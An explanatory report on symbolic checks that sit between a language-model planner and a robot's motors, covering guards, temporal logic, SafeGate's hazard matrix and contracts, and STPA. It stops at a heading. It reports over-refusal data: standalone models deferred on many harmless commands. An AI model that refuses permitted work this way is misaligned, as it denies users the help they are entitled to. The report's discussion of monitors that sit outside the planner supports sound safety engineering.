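# Symbolic and formal checks on the physical actions of language model agents

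## How a language model controls a robot, and where a check can sit

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models to decide what a robot does next, and they now also use vision-language models, which take camera images as well as words. The robots work in homes, laboratories and workplaces, where a wrong action can scald somebody or ruin equipment. A symbolic check is a program that sits between the model's proposal and the robot's motors. It has a list of conditions written in a formal notation, which it compares with a description of the surroundings made up of true-or-false statements. It then allows or blocks the proposed action. Engineers used such conditions to verify software and factory controllers long before language models. Language models make checking harder because a person can now type any sentence, in a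 kitchen that no engineer has modelled, and the robot will try to act on it.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose somebody tells a household robot, "Heat this cup in the microwave and bring it to my daughter." The planner, which is the language model that proposes the robot's actions, receives this sentence, a description of the scene and a list of skills. A skill is a named action the robot can carry out, such as open(microwave). Developers can present the skills as functions in a programming language. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) gives the example of a function goto, which takes a destination as text and returns true if the robot got there. The paper's scene description is a graph of regions and objects. A link between two regions means the robot can drive between them, and a link between an object and a region means the robot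 can reach the object from that region.

For the cup, a planner might answer with this list:

```
 0  open(microwave)
 1  pick(cup)
 2  put_in(cup, microwave)
 3  close(microwave)
 4  switch_on(microwave)
 5  wait
 6  switch_off(microwave)
 7  open(microwave)
 8  pick(cup)
 9  goto(daughter)
10  hand_over(cup, daughter)
```

A separate program, the controller, turns each line into joint angles, wheel speeds and gripper forces. The system must also match the word "cup" to the particular cup the user pointed at. Linking a symbol to an object or condition that the robot perceives is called grounding.

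Not every robot works through named skills. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) arranges the field along a spectrum. At one end, software maps language to a formal representation, and ready-made detectors and controllers connect its symbols to the world. At the other end, a single trained model maps words and images directly to gripper positions or joint states. Such end-to-end models need more data, but they can express things that have no predefined symbol. They contain no explicit step such as open(microwave), so a check has less to inspect. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a general model such as GPT-6 Astra repeatedly proposes a step and then looks at new camera images. In some of these systems, the general model calls an end-to-end model as one of its skills.

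### Three rules for one cup

Three rules will accompany the cup from here on.

1. The robot must not switch the microwave on with metal inside.
2. No open hot drink may be within reach of a small child.
3. The robot must switch the microwave off within three steps of switching it on.

To test the rules, a program needs predicates. A predicate is a statement about the world or an action that is true or false, for instance hot(cup) or in(cup, microwave). The world state is the system's current record of predicates and their values. A check reads this record, which can be wrong because cameras and detectors make mistakes. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as a fixed, finite set of objects plus tables of true-or-false features over them. A spoon that nobody listed is absent from the state, so Rule 1 can't catch it, however carefully the rule is written.

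The rules also differ in when a program should test them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts conditions into guards, invariants and abort conditions. It defines them over a trace, which is the recorded or predicted sequence of actions and world states. Here, the world states are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and action aᵢ starts from state sᵢ (the paper numbers the actions one higher, which changes nothing else).

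- A guard g belongs to one kind of action: whenever aᵢ is of that kind, g must be true in sᵢ.
- An invariant φ must be true in every sᵢ.
- An abort condition α describes a danger and must be false in every sᵢ. If it becomes true, the robot stops at once.

Rule 1 is a guard on switch_on(microwave). Rule 2 is an invariant because it applies no matter which action brought the drink near the child. An abort condition for the same task could be smoke(microwave).

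An abort condition is logically equivalent to an invariant stated in the negative, so "smoke never" means the same as "always no smoke". The two differ in how a system handles them. During execution, Obi and colleagues' monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it, and any failure halts the robot permanently. A more forgiving design might let the planner look for an alternative after a broken invariant, but still stop the robot immediately if there is smoke.

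Choosing between a guard and an invariant takes some thought even for rule 1. A guard checks for metal only when the microwave is switched on, so it would miss metal that gets in while the microwave runs. This hardly matters with an ordinary household door interlock, because opening the door cuts the power. For a laboratory heater without an interlock, the designer should write an invariant.

Rule 2 depends on the daughter's age, which the instruction doesn't give. Obi and colleagues, whose own example is a robot told to bring hot coffee to somebody's daughter, keep a profile of the person that explicitly lists what the system does not know.

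### What an action needs and what it changes

A check that looks ahead must predict what the world state will be after each action. The usual notation for this is the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which dates from 1998. It describes an action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can take place, and its effects, which are the predicates the action changes. Here is switch_on:

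```
(:action switch_on
  :parameters   (?m - microwave)
  :precondition (and (robot_at ?m) (closed ?m) (not (on ?m)))
  :effect       (and (on ?m)
                     (forall (?x - item)
                       (when (in ?x ?m) (hot ?x)))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders. The robot must be at the microwave, the door must be closed, and the microwave must be off. Afterwards the microwave is on, and whatever was inside is hot. Basic PDDL treats this change as instant, though a real cup takes a minute to heat. Every predicate not listed in the effects keeps its old value.

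Under that convention, prediction takes little compute, but an omission can make it wrong. Without the last two lines, the predicted cup stays cold until it reaches the daughter. A check of rule 2 would then approve the plan, even if the formula for rule 2 were perfect, and the child would get a hot drink. This is a missed hazard, which means an unsafe command, plan or action that the check lets through.

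A designer can write rule 1 as one more precondition, next to (closed ?m):

```
(not (exists (?x - item) (and (in ?x ?m) (metal ?x))))
```

Unlike an ordinary precondition, which records what the action needs in order to succeed, the guard records what the designer permits. A microwave will switch on with a fork in it, so an ordinary precondition would not rule that out. Keeping the two separate makes it easier to tell later whether a plan failed because it was impossible or because it was dangerous.

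### Rules about order and time

Preconditions look at one state. Rule 3 spans several, and for that designers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The most common variety is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". For conditions p and q, and counting from the current position in the trace:

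- always p: p is true now and at every later position.
- eventually p: p is true now or at some later position.
- next p: p is true at the following position.
- p until q: q becomes true at some position, and p is true at every position before that.

If each position holds a world state and the action starting from it, the three rules become:

```
1. always ( switch_on(microwave) →
            ¬∃x ( in(x, microwave) ∧ metal(x) ) )

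2. always ¬∃x ∃p ( drink(x) ∧ hot(x) ∧ uncovered(x)
                   ∧ small_child(p) ∧ within_reach(x, p) )

3. always ( switch_on(microwave) →
            next off ∨ next next off ∨ next next next off )
```

The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∃x means "there is some x", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and "off" is short for switch_off(microwave).

When the plan is checked against these rules, the guard of rule 1 checks for metal at step 4 and finds only the cup, which is not metal. Rule 3 then requires a switch_off at step 5, 6 or 7, and the plan has one at step 6. If the daughter is small, the plan violates rule 2 in the state after goto(daughter), before any handover, because the cup is already within her reach. The plan would satisfy rule 2 if the robot put a lid on the cup before setting off.

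*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that adds a separate constraint module to a language model planner. The paper translates "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" as: not is_grabbed(A) until is_in(B, C). Under the standard definition of "until", this formula also requires B to end up in C at some point, which the English sentence does not. A robot that touches neither object would obey the sentence but violate the formula. A variant called "weak until" removes the extra requirement.

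Rules that forbid something differ in the same way from rules that require something to happen eventually. A robot breaks a prohibition at an identifiable moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A requirement such as "the robot eventually switches the microwave off" can't be shown broken at any moment, because switch_off might still come next however long the microwave has been running. Computer scientists call the prohibitions safety properties and the requirements liveness properties. A safety property in this sense need not involve injury, so "never put the blue cup on the top shelf" is one too.

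The three-step limit puts rule 3 in the first group, because a monitor can detect a violation once three steps pass without a switch_off. However, the limit is measured in steps, and a single "wait" step could last twenty minutes. Designers who need to limit elapsed time can use metric temporal logic, which attaches clock intervals to the operators.

A finished plan is easier to judge because a program can look through the whole sequence and decide whether a goal came true. Li and colleagues define their logic on finite traces, which allows this kind of check. They built it mainly to state what a plan should accomplish, with a connective "then" for order. They did not implement "always" or "until", so the logic cannot express rule 2 directly. Prohibitions alone are not enough either, because a robot that never moves obeys all three rules about the cup. Only the task itself, "eventually the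 daughter has the cup", rules that out.

### Four points at which a check can act

The earliest place for a check is at the command, before the planner has produced anything. A check here can use the words of the command, the scene and whatever the system knows about the people present. It can stop an instruction that is harmful in itself, such as putting a phone into water, and stopping disrupts little because the robot hasn't touched anything yet. But there is no plan to check, so Obi and colleagues ask whether any plan that a planner might plausibly generate for the command could lead to a hazardous situation. This is hard to judge from the command alone. Nothing in "Heat this cup" indicates that the planner will leave a metal spoon in the cup.

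Once the planner has written its list, a program can predict the whole trace from the effects and test every rule at every position. It often does this by turning the rules into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the trace step by step. This lets it check order and time limits before the robot starts, when the plan is still easy to fix. But because the check only examines a prediction, it misses unpredicted events, such as a child wandering in during step 5 or a door not quite closing. Planners that propose one skill at a time may also never produce a complete list to check.

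Checking each action just before it starts uses a newly perceived world state, which now includes a predicate for the child who wandered in. But by then the cup may already be hot and in the gripper, and refusing goto(daughter) leaves the robot standing there holding it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a fixed rule against hot objects near children stops a robot halfway, still holding a hot pan. Shields, which designers compute from the rules in advance, partly address this problem by blocking actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

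A check also depends on how much of the past it receives. In LEASH, the reviewing model gets the current images and the last five executed actions. In the plan above, switch_on would no longer be among those five by the time of hand_over, though switch_off would still be there as a hint, and an ordinary camera doesn't show heat. A world state avoids this problem by keeping hot(cup) true until something changes it. A check can also miss hazards that arise partway through a long skill, since a check at the start of "serve the drink" comes well before the pouring. Zhu and colleagues add a gate inside the skill for operations such as opening the gripper or pouring.

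The last check can sit at the motor command, where a filter can limit speed and force, keep joints within their range and hold the arm away from bodies, whatever the planner proposed. Unlike the earlier checks, this filter responds to the movement as it happens. But it has no information about what the movement means, and as Zhu and colleagues point out, a collision-free path can still end with an electronic device in water. A higher-level monitor can supply that information. In Kim and colleagues' example, the monitor responds to "hot pan, child approaching" by setting a keep-out zone of 1.0 metre, instead of the 0.3 metres used for plain collision avoidance, and the motor-level filter steers around it. For an end-to-end model, the command and the motor command may be the only points where a check can sit.

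Papers don't name these points consistently. Kim and colleagues use "action gate" for a check on motor commands, while Zhu and colleagues use it for the review of a proposed skill.

### Why a planner's refusal is not a check

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and a planner may well refuse to put a phone in water. But the same model produces both the plan and the refusal from the same input, so anything that misleads it about the plan, such as a deceptive prompt or an unusual kitchen, can also mislead it about whether to refuse. Kim and colleagues accept that this training improves typical behaviour, but object that the architecture has nothing to stop the model's wrong decisions from reaching the motors.

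With a separate check, the robot carries out only proposals that have passed the check. Yang and colleagues' module can stop the robot regardless of how the planner works internally, and the language model only explains the verdict. Ravichandran and colleagues use a second language model to fit the designer's rules to the current scene, but they keep the user's text away from it so that a malicious prompt cannot reach it directly. In LEASH, the planner has no standing permission to move the robot, and each approval covers one task, action or operation.

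A separate check can use a trained model instead of symbolic rules. The gates in LEASH, for example, get a safety score between 0 and 1 from a trained model and compare it with a threshold. This suits hazards for which nobody wrote a predicate, but it gives no condition that a person can read and verify in advance. A symbolic check provides such a condition but detects only what the condition covers. Either kind can also produce a false block, which stops a safe command, plan or action.

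Kim and colleagues recommend that the check share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure when the check is a large model, because models from different companies learn from overlapping data and may fail in the same cases. A purely symbolic check avoids that overlap in its logic, but it still depends on another source for its world state. If the same vision model supplies both the planner and the check with metal(cup) = false, both will approve the cup with the gold rim.

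## Turning a risk assessment into a decision and a list of conditions

The three rules for the cup had no stated reasons. In practice, somebody has to work out which dangers a task brings and which of them justify a condition. Engineers call this risk assessment, and the general standard for it is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). Obi and colleagues take from it a three-step chain: hazard → hazardous situation → harm.

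A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a cup of coffee at 80 degrees. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, such as when a child can reach the cup. Harm is the injury or damage that results, in this case a scald.

Most conditions that a program can test before an action concern the middle link, the hazardous situation. The coffee has to be hot because the user asked for hot coffee, and no condition helps once the child is scalded. But the robot can control who gets near the cup and whether the cup has a lid. Rule 2 describes a hazardous situation and forbids it.

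Obi and colleagues turn the chain into a definition of a safe command:

```
Safe(c, E, u)  means:  for every state sᵢ in the trace
                       and every situation h in HS(c, E, u),
                       h does not hold in sᵢ
```

Here c is the command, E the scene, u the profile of the person the robot serves, and HS the set of foreseeable hazardous situations. If HS is empty, every command counts as safe, so the result depends heavily on who or what fills it. The definition also requires a person, so a robot that drops a phone into water in an empty room creates no hazardous situation, although the same paper counts damage to objects among its physical hazards. ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment.

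### The standards in force

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is current, but it is being revised. CEN, the European standards body, accepted comments on its draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), until December 2025 and lists April 2027 as the publication date.

The relevant standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots", which would include the robot with the cup. ISO confirmed this edition in 2020 and has since marked it for revision. In June 2026 its successor, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft also covers service robots in professional and commercial use.

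ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and new editions of both its parts appeared in February 2025. The second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products and service robots to which the public has access. Under a note in its scope, laboratory automation does not count as medical use, so an arm in a chemistry laboratory can fall under the standard. But the scope also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids, and hazards from the movement of arms on mobile platforms. The builder of a mobile robot that carries acid between benches therefore needs other guidance on both hazards.

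ISO 13482 also has gaps. It assumes that people use the robot for its intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable conditions, and these are hard to define for a machine that accepts any sentence as an instruction. ISO warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed when the standard came out, so a designer writing a guard such as "contact force below so many newtons" can't copy a complete set of limits from it.

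A standard of this kind guides manufacturers, who have months to study a design, but doesn't tell a program how to handle a command that someone has just typed. In April 2026, Obi and colleagues presented SafeGate, a system they built to make that decision in six stages. SafeGate uses the conceptual framework of ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 but doesn't load the text of either, so a command that passes has not necessarily met either standard.

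### Listing the hazards

SafeGate first gives a language model the command, a description of the scene, what the system knows about the person, and a statement of the robot's abilities. The model then works through a matrix of three levels and four categories. At the task level, it uses only the command to identify what can go wrong with the action and the object, regardless of where they are. The environment level adds the scene, and the user level adds the person's profile.

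Physical hazards are injury and damage. Psychological ones include fright and loss of privacy. A hazard is operational if the task exceeds what the robot can safely do, and consequential if the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind. For the cup, the twelve cells might contain the following:

| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hot liquid scalds; metal sparks in the microwave | None | A full cup slops over when the robot brakes | The microwave stays on |
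| Environment | A toy in the hallway tips the robot | The robot enters a bedroom unannounced | The camera cannot see into the cup | The cup ends up at the edge of a table |
| User | The daughter may be too young for a hot drink | The approaching robot frightens her | She can't reach the gripper | She leaves the cup where a baby finds it |

For each hazard, the model records the mechanism, the severity on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, whether any condition could prevent the hazard, and the model's confidence. It also lists missing information and marks each gap as critical or not. The daughter's age is one such gap, because a nineteen-year-old can take an open mug but a toddler can't.

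### Templates written by people

A program can't enforce a hazard described in prose, so the second stage links each one to a template. People write these templates in advance. Each template covers one class of hazard and contains the invariants, guards and abort conditions that prevent it, with blanks for the objects. One for hot drinks might look like this:

```
hazard class   hot_drink(?d)

invariant      ¬∃p ( small_child(p) ∧ within_reach(?d, p)
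                     ∧ hot(?d) ∧ uncovered(?d) )

guard          goto(q):  ¬( small_child(q) ∧ holding(?d)
                            ∧ hot(?d) ∧ uncovered(?d) )

abort          spilled(?d)
```

The system then replaces ?d with the cup. The invariant deliberately has no blank for the child, because SafeGate fills blanks with things that the command mentions. It would fill such a blank with the daughter, and the condition would not cover a visiting toddler.

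Obi and colleagues wrote the first set of templates themselves, drawing on ISO 13482. They don't describe how the system picks a template for each hazard, which matters because the later stages process a wrong match as if it were correct. If the scald is matched to the "hot surfaces" template, for example, those stages use conditions about touching the microwave door.

When no template fits, SafeGate stops and asks the user to write one. This lets the library expand as the household needs new templates. But the user also wants the command carried out, and Obi and colleagues describe no review of what the user writes.

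### Reject, defer or authorize

The third stage goes down a fixed list and makes its decision using the first line that applies. By default, "severe" means a severity of high or critical.

```
1  A hazard with a template is severe and
   nothing can prevent it                      → reject
2  A hazard with a template is severe and
   nobody knows whether it is preventable      → defer, ask the user
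3  A hazard has no template                    → defer, write a template
4  A critical fact is missing                  → defer, ask the user
5  A hazard with a template is critical, but
   the model is unsure that it exists          → defer, ask the user
6  None of the above                           → authorize
```

The program makes this decision without a language model. The same input always gives the same result, and the program reports which line applied, so an engineer can later find out why a command was allowed.

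Almost everything the list tests is a language model's judgement. Suppose the model classifies a scald as unpreventable but moderate, and the hazard has a template. Line 1 doesn't apply because of the moderate rating, so the list authorizes the command. Obi and colleagues say authorization means that all identified hazards are preventable, but their formula checks this only for severe ones.

The order of the lines also has a side effect. The paper gives throwing a knife at a person as an example of an instruction that is certain to be rejected. Line 1 covers only hazards that have a template, so if the library had none for thrown objects, the instruction would reach line 3. The robot still wouldn't throw the knife, but the system would invite the user to write a template for that hazard.

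A parent might say, "Heat this cup in the microwave and bring it to my daughter." If the model lists the scald and the sparks as severe but preventable, and both have templates, lines 1 to 3 don't apply. The daughter's age is missing and critical, so line 4 applies and the system asks how old she is. Once the parent answers "four", SafeGate can repeat the hazard analysis with the new profile. If no critical gap remains and nothing else has come up, the command reaches line 6. If the model had not marked the age as critical, the command would have reached line 6 on the first pass, without the question.

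### The contract for the cup

An authorized command gets what Obi and colleagues call a task safety contract. A program collects the conditions from all matched templates, fills in the blanks and removes duplicates. With suitable templates, the contract for the cup could read:

```
Invariants
  I1  ¬∃p ( small_child(p) ∧ within_reach(cup, p)
            ∧ hot(cup) ∧ uncovered(cup) )
  I2  states_on(microwave) ≤ 3

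Guards
  G1  switch_on(microwave):
            ¬∃x ( in(x, microwave) ∧ metal(x) )
  G2  goto(q):
            ¬( small_child(q) ∧ holding(cup)
               ∧ hot(cup) ∧ uncovered(cup) )

Abort conditions
  A1  smoke(microwave)
  A2  spilled(cup)
```

I1 expresses rule 2 and G1 expresses rule 1. Rule 3, the time limit, can't be expressed directly because each condition in a contract applies to a single state. I2 instead uses a counter, states_on, which gives the number of consecutive states in which the microwave has been on. If the robot switches the microwave off within three steps, the counter never exceeds three.

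I1 is not enough without G2, because SafeGate's monitor tests invariants only after an action. With I1 alone, the robot would halt only after it had carried an open hot drink to a four-year-old. G2 prevents this by keeping the robot from setting off.

The program also checks every predicate against a fixed vocabulary, but it only gives a warning when a predicate is unknown. If someone makes a typo such as "spiled(cup)" in a template and misses the warning, the resulting abort condition may never come true.

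### Simulating the plan

SafeGate next turns the contract into ordinary sentences and adds them to the planner's prompt. Because the planner can fail to follow them, the fifth stage checks the predicted trace of the finished plan. The program tracks where the robot and the objects are, what the robot holds, which things are hot or sharp, how far away people are, which doors are open and which appliances are on.

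The eleven-line plan for the cup passes G1, and the counter in I2 only gets to two, but G2 fails just before step 9, goto(daughter). The program returns a record with the step, the action and the condition. The planner can repair the plan by adding cover(cup) between opening the microwave and picking up the cup, if the robot has such a skill and a lid within reach. If the planner had put a metal lid on before heating, G1 would have failed instead. After a set number of failed repairs, SafeGate changes its decision from authorize to reject.

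Obi and colleagues check the constraints with Z3, a solver that takes a set of logical and arithmetical constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. If the plan is fixed and the starting state is completely known, no solver is needed, because a program can compute each state and check it directly. A solver becomes useful when something is unknown. For example, the child might sit anywhere between one and three metres from the table, and the designer might want to know whether any distance in that range would break I1. Obi and colleagues don't explain how they encode the plan for Z3, so it is unclear whether SafeGate handles cases like this.

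In the last stage, the monitor checks the same contract against the perceived world state during execution. For any violation, it records the time, the action and the violated formula.

Starting with the decision, every stage of SafeGate except the planner follows fixed rules. Those rules can only enforce what the model listed and what the templates contain. If the model leaves a hazard off its list, the robot is still dangerous even when every later stage runs correctly.

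### What the test measured

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 assistance, navigation and manipulation commands they had compiled. Experts had labelled each command as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For comparison, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each received the same information in a single prompt and made the same three-way decision. The published percentages fit 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, which add up to 229 rather than 230. The counts below are based on these figures.

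| | Safe, authorized | Unsafe, authorized | Safe, deferred | Ambiguous, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 of 83 (92.8%) | 0 of 100 | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 of 83 (51.8%) | 0 of 100 | 40 of 83 (48.2%) | 42 of 46 (91.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 of 83 (12.0%) | 0 of 100 | 66 of 83 (79.5%) | 33 of 46 (71.7%) |

SafeGate let through no unsafe commands, but GPT-4o and Gemini also let through none without it. (Two systems that check written constraints, SELP and Ravichandran and colleagues' RoboGuard, let through 26 and 39.) So the test gives no evidence that the matrix and the templates make GPT-4o better at stopping unsafe commands, because GPT-4o already stopped them all. They did cut the false blocks from 40 to 6. That is a gain for a household robot, since few people would keep one that questions half of all harmless requests.

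The results on ambiguous commands are less encouraging. Obi and colleagues define these as commands for which the correct answer is to ask for more information, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when nobody knows what the bottle contains. By that definition, SafeGate got 33 of 46 wrong, while GPT-4o alone got 4 wrong. Obi and colleagues describe SafeGate's deferral as selective and argue that it authorizes the ambiguous commands "it can resolve through structured reasoning", but they concede that this behaviour needs further work.

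The word "selective" has some justification, since 13 of SafeGate's 21 deferrals (62%) concerned ambiguous commands, against 45% for GPT-4o alone. But the results don't show that SafeGate resolved the other 33 ambiguous commands. The paper doesn't report how many of these it authorized and how many it rejected, or whether the authorized ones were harmless. The 0% figure for unsafe commands doesn't settle this either, because it excludes every command labeled "ambiguous" and so would miss a robot bringing an unidentified bottle to a child.

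The benchmark is also synthetic, and the same group wrote both the templates and the commands, so the templates may fit these commands better than they would fit a real family's requests. Even if the 100 unsafe commands were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

A second experiment used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Ten combined harmless elements into a danger, ten lacked important information, and ten left a danger behind after the task. SafeGate blocked all 30, which is surprising because it deferred on little more than a quarter of the ambiguous commands in the benchmark. All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have scored just as well. Obi and colleagues report that the contract, the simulation of plans and the monitor worked as intended in trials on a real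 robot, but they give no counts.

### Starting from the actions instead

SafeGate's matrix starts with a command and identifies what could go wrong, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the actions a controller can take. STPA is based on the premise that many accidents happen without any component failing, because parts that work as designed interact badly.

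Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and which feedback comes back. For every control action in the diagram, they look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each of these could come about. For the last line of the plan, hand_over(cup, daughter), the third step might give:

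| Way of being unsafe | What happens | Condition that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot omits the action | It arrives and never lets go, and the child tugs at the cup | Hand over or move away within two steps of arriving |
| The robot performs it when it is dangerous | The child gets an open hot drink | Guard: the cup is covered or no longer hot |
| The timing or order is wrong | The gripper opens before she has hold of the cup | Guard: holds(daughter, cup) |
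| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens halfway and the cup tips | Once the gripper starts to open, it opens fully |

The contract above mentions only the hot drink. The three rules leave out the child's grip, although a dropped cup is perhaps the most likely accident.

The omitted action is hard to handle in any system built on guards, because a guard can only prevent an action. A guard can even cause the omission by blocking hand_over. The half-open gripper needs a check inside the skill.

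Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used STPA on a two-armed robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. They combined it with SHARD, which checks each service the robot provides for omission, unwanted action, early or late timing, and wrong values. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, even though every component was working. The workflow therefore contains explicit conditions between its phases. One of these, a guard in this report's terms, prevents the radiographer from triggering the X-ray until the patient has consented, is in position and is not moving.

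Stefanakos and colleagues had an advantage that the designer of a household robot lacks, because they worked out the procedure beforehand with radiographers and patient representatives, and it has eight phases in a known order. They point out that SHARD's findings lose much of their value if the finished system departs from the design the analysts studied. A language model planner may produce a new sequence for every command, so analysts can examine each skill but not every order in which the planner might combine them.

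STPA also takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues count that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. The plan for the cup uses nine different skills, so at the same rate it could produce up to 36 unsafe control actions and 144 scenarios. People could analyze these by hand once, at the design stage, and put the resulting conditions into the templates that SafeGate looks up. Repeating the analysis by hand for each new command would be too much work, so people have tried using language models to do it.

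### How well language models list hazards

In their own test, Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it to list 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. The paper cites two earlier evaluations of older models, which found about half or fewer of the outputs correct.

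GPT-4o did even better on the scenarios behind the hazards, with 49 out of 50 rated correct and useful. But 22 of those were about hazards from entirely different systems, which the researchers had included in the prompt. One is about a satellite that can't collect scientific data. If annotators accept a satellite failure as a useful finding about wheel brakes, the 98% rating is weak evidence of quality. The case also comes from a published handbook, which the researchers acknowledge GPT-4o may have been trained on.

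More importantly for a robot, the annotators judged only what GPT-4o had listed. Their scores measure how much of the list is right but not how many hazards it omits, and the robot will miss those omitted hazards when it moves.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* by Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gives an indirect idea of how much can be missing from an analysis. Five models from different companies used the same software and instructions to analyse an emergency brake for cars, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a fourfold difference makes it hard to trust that any single run is complete.

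The software makes some omissions less likely by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and way the action could be unsafe. The model must either fill each slot or justify why nothing applies, so it can't skip the question of what happens if, for example, the robot never lets go of the cup. However, the model itself lists the controllers and actions in an earlier step, and an action missing from that list gets no slots.

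Tetteh and colleagues also describe typical failures of such tools. Models cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their software therefore flags words like "adequate" and "timely". A similar filter would help anyone who lets a model draft templates, because "adequate distance from the child" can't be written as a predicate until someone replaces "adequate" with a number.

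SafeGate's model must list the hazards and also rate how severe each one is and whether anything can prevent it, because the decision depends on those ratings. Raeisdanaei and colleagues think models are better suited to identifying what can go wrong, and doubt that they can reason well about severity or about how far people could control a hazard. They didn't test this opinion. If they are right, SafeGate's weak point is the ratings used in the first two lines of its decision list.

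### A hazard that nobody lists

Water heated in a smooth, clean cup in a microwave can get hotter than its boiling point without bubbling, then boil over violently when jolted. In the plan, the jolt would come at step 8, when the robot picks up the cup, and none of the three rules covers this hazard.

If SafeGate's model lists the hazard but the library has no template for it, the system defers and someone has to deal with the question. If the model doesn't list the hazard, it triggers no rule in the decision list, and the command ends at "authorize". The contract then contains no waiting time after heating. The simulation finds no fault because the only modeled effect of switch_on is that the cup becomes hot. The monitor has spilled(cup) as an abort condition, but this becomes true only after water has left the cup.

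Obi and colleagues criticise systems with constraints written in advance because these catch only what an engineer thought of. In SafeGate, a model writes a new list of constraints for each command, so it can account for the particular kitchen and daughter involved. But SafeGate still allows anything the list doesn't cover.

A designer could reverse that default and authorize a command only if a person has reviewed every pairing of skill and object in it. The system would then defer a command to heat water or soup until someone had reviewed that specific pairing.

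## Translating written rules into conditions a machine can test

SafeGate's templates came from people who could already write conditions in logic, but most safety rules exist only as sentences in laboratory manuals, on chemical labels or in a parent's instructions. Rule translation turns such a sentence into a condition that a program can test. Language models now do much of this translation, and their mistakes are easy to overlook because a wrong condition still runs without errors.

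### One rule in three forms

The designer first has to choose what to translate into. Take rule 1 for the cup, "The robot must not switch the microwave on with metal inside." It could become a typed record, which is a form with a fixed set of fields:

```
type          forbidden_contents
entities      microwave, metal
scope         switch_on
predicate     nothing in the microwave is metal
severity      high
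intervention  block
```

A safety officer can review this without any training in logic. But the record doesn't run by itself. A programmer has to write a check for each type in advance, and the record only supplies the details. Rule 3, the three-step limit, would need a type for time limits. If the library has none, the translation fails, or the model squeezes the rule into a type that doesn't fit. (AgentSpec, a rule language for language model agents, also separates the trigger, the condition and the response, but lets designers combine them more freely.)

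In temporal logic, the same rule is the "always" formula from earlier, which forbids switch_on whenever some x in the microwave is metal. Standard linear temporal logic has no way to write "some x", so a program replaces that part with one condition for each object in the world state. The logic can express all three rules about the cup, and existing tools can decide whether two formulas are equivalent or contradict each other. However, the reviewer needs training, and simple rules can become long formulas. Safety Chip, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, translates household rules into temporal logic. In its formula for "you can visit hallway at most three times", the hallway appears thirteen times.

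A Python function could handle that rule with a counter. For the metal, it might look like this:

```
def may_switch_on(state):
    for x in state.contents("microwave"):
        if state.is_metal(x):
            return False
    return True
```

Python can express any condition a program can compute, including ones about distances and temperatures, and any programmer can read it. But no program can decide in general whether two Python functions always give the same answer. This function also has a flaw that a reviewer might miss. If the camera can't see into the cup, is_metal might return None, Python's value for "no answer". Python treats None as false in an "if", so the function lets the microwave start. A safer version would permit the action only if every object is known not to be metal.

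*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) has language models write the same constraints in PDDL, in PDDL3 (an extension with conditions on the whole plan), in Python code for the solver Z3, and in temporal logic. The temporal logic version puts the starting state, the actions and the goal in one long formula. Editing that formula was impractical, so the paper left out constraints that change the starting state.

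### LabGuard's record for a chemistry rule

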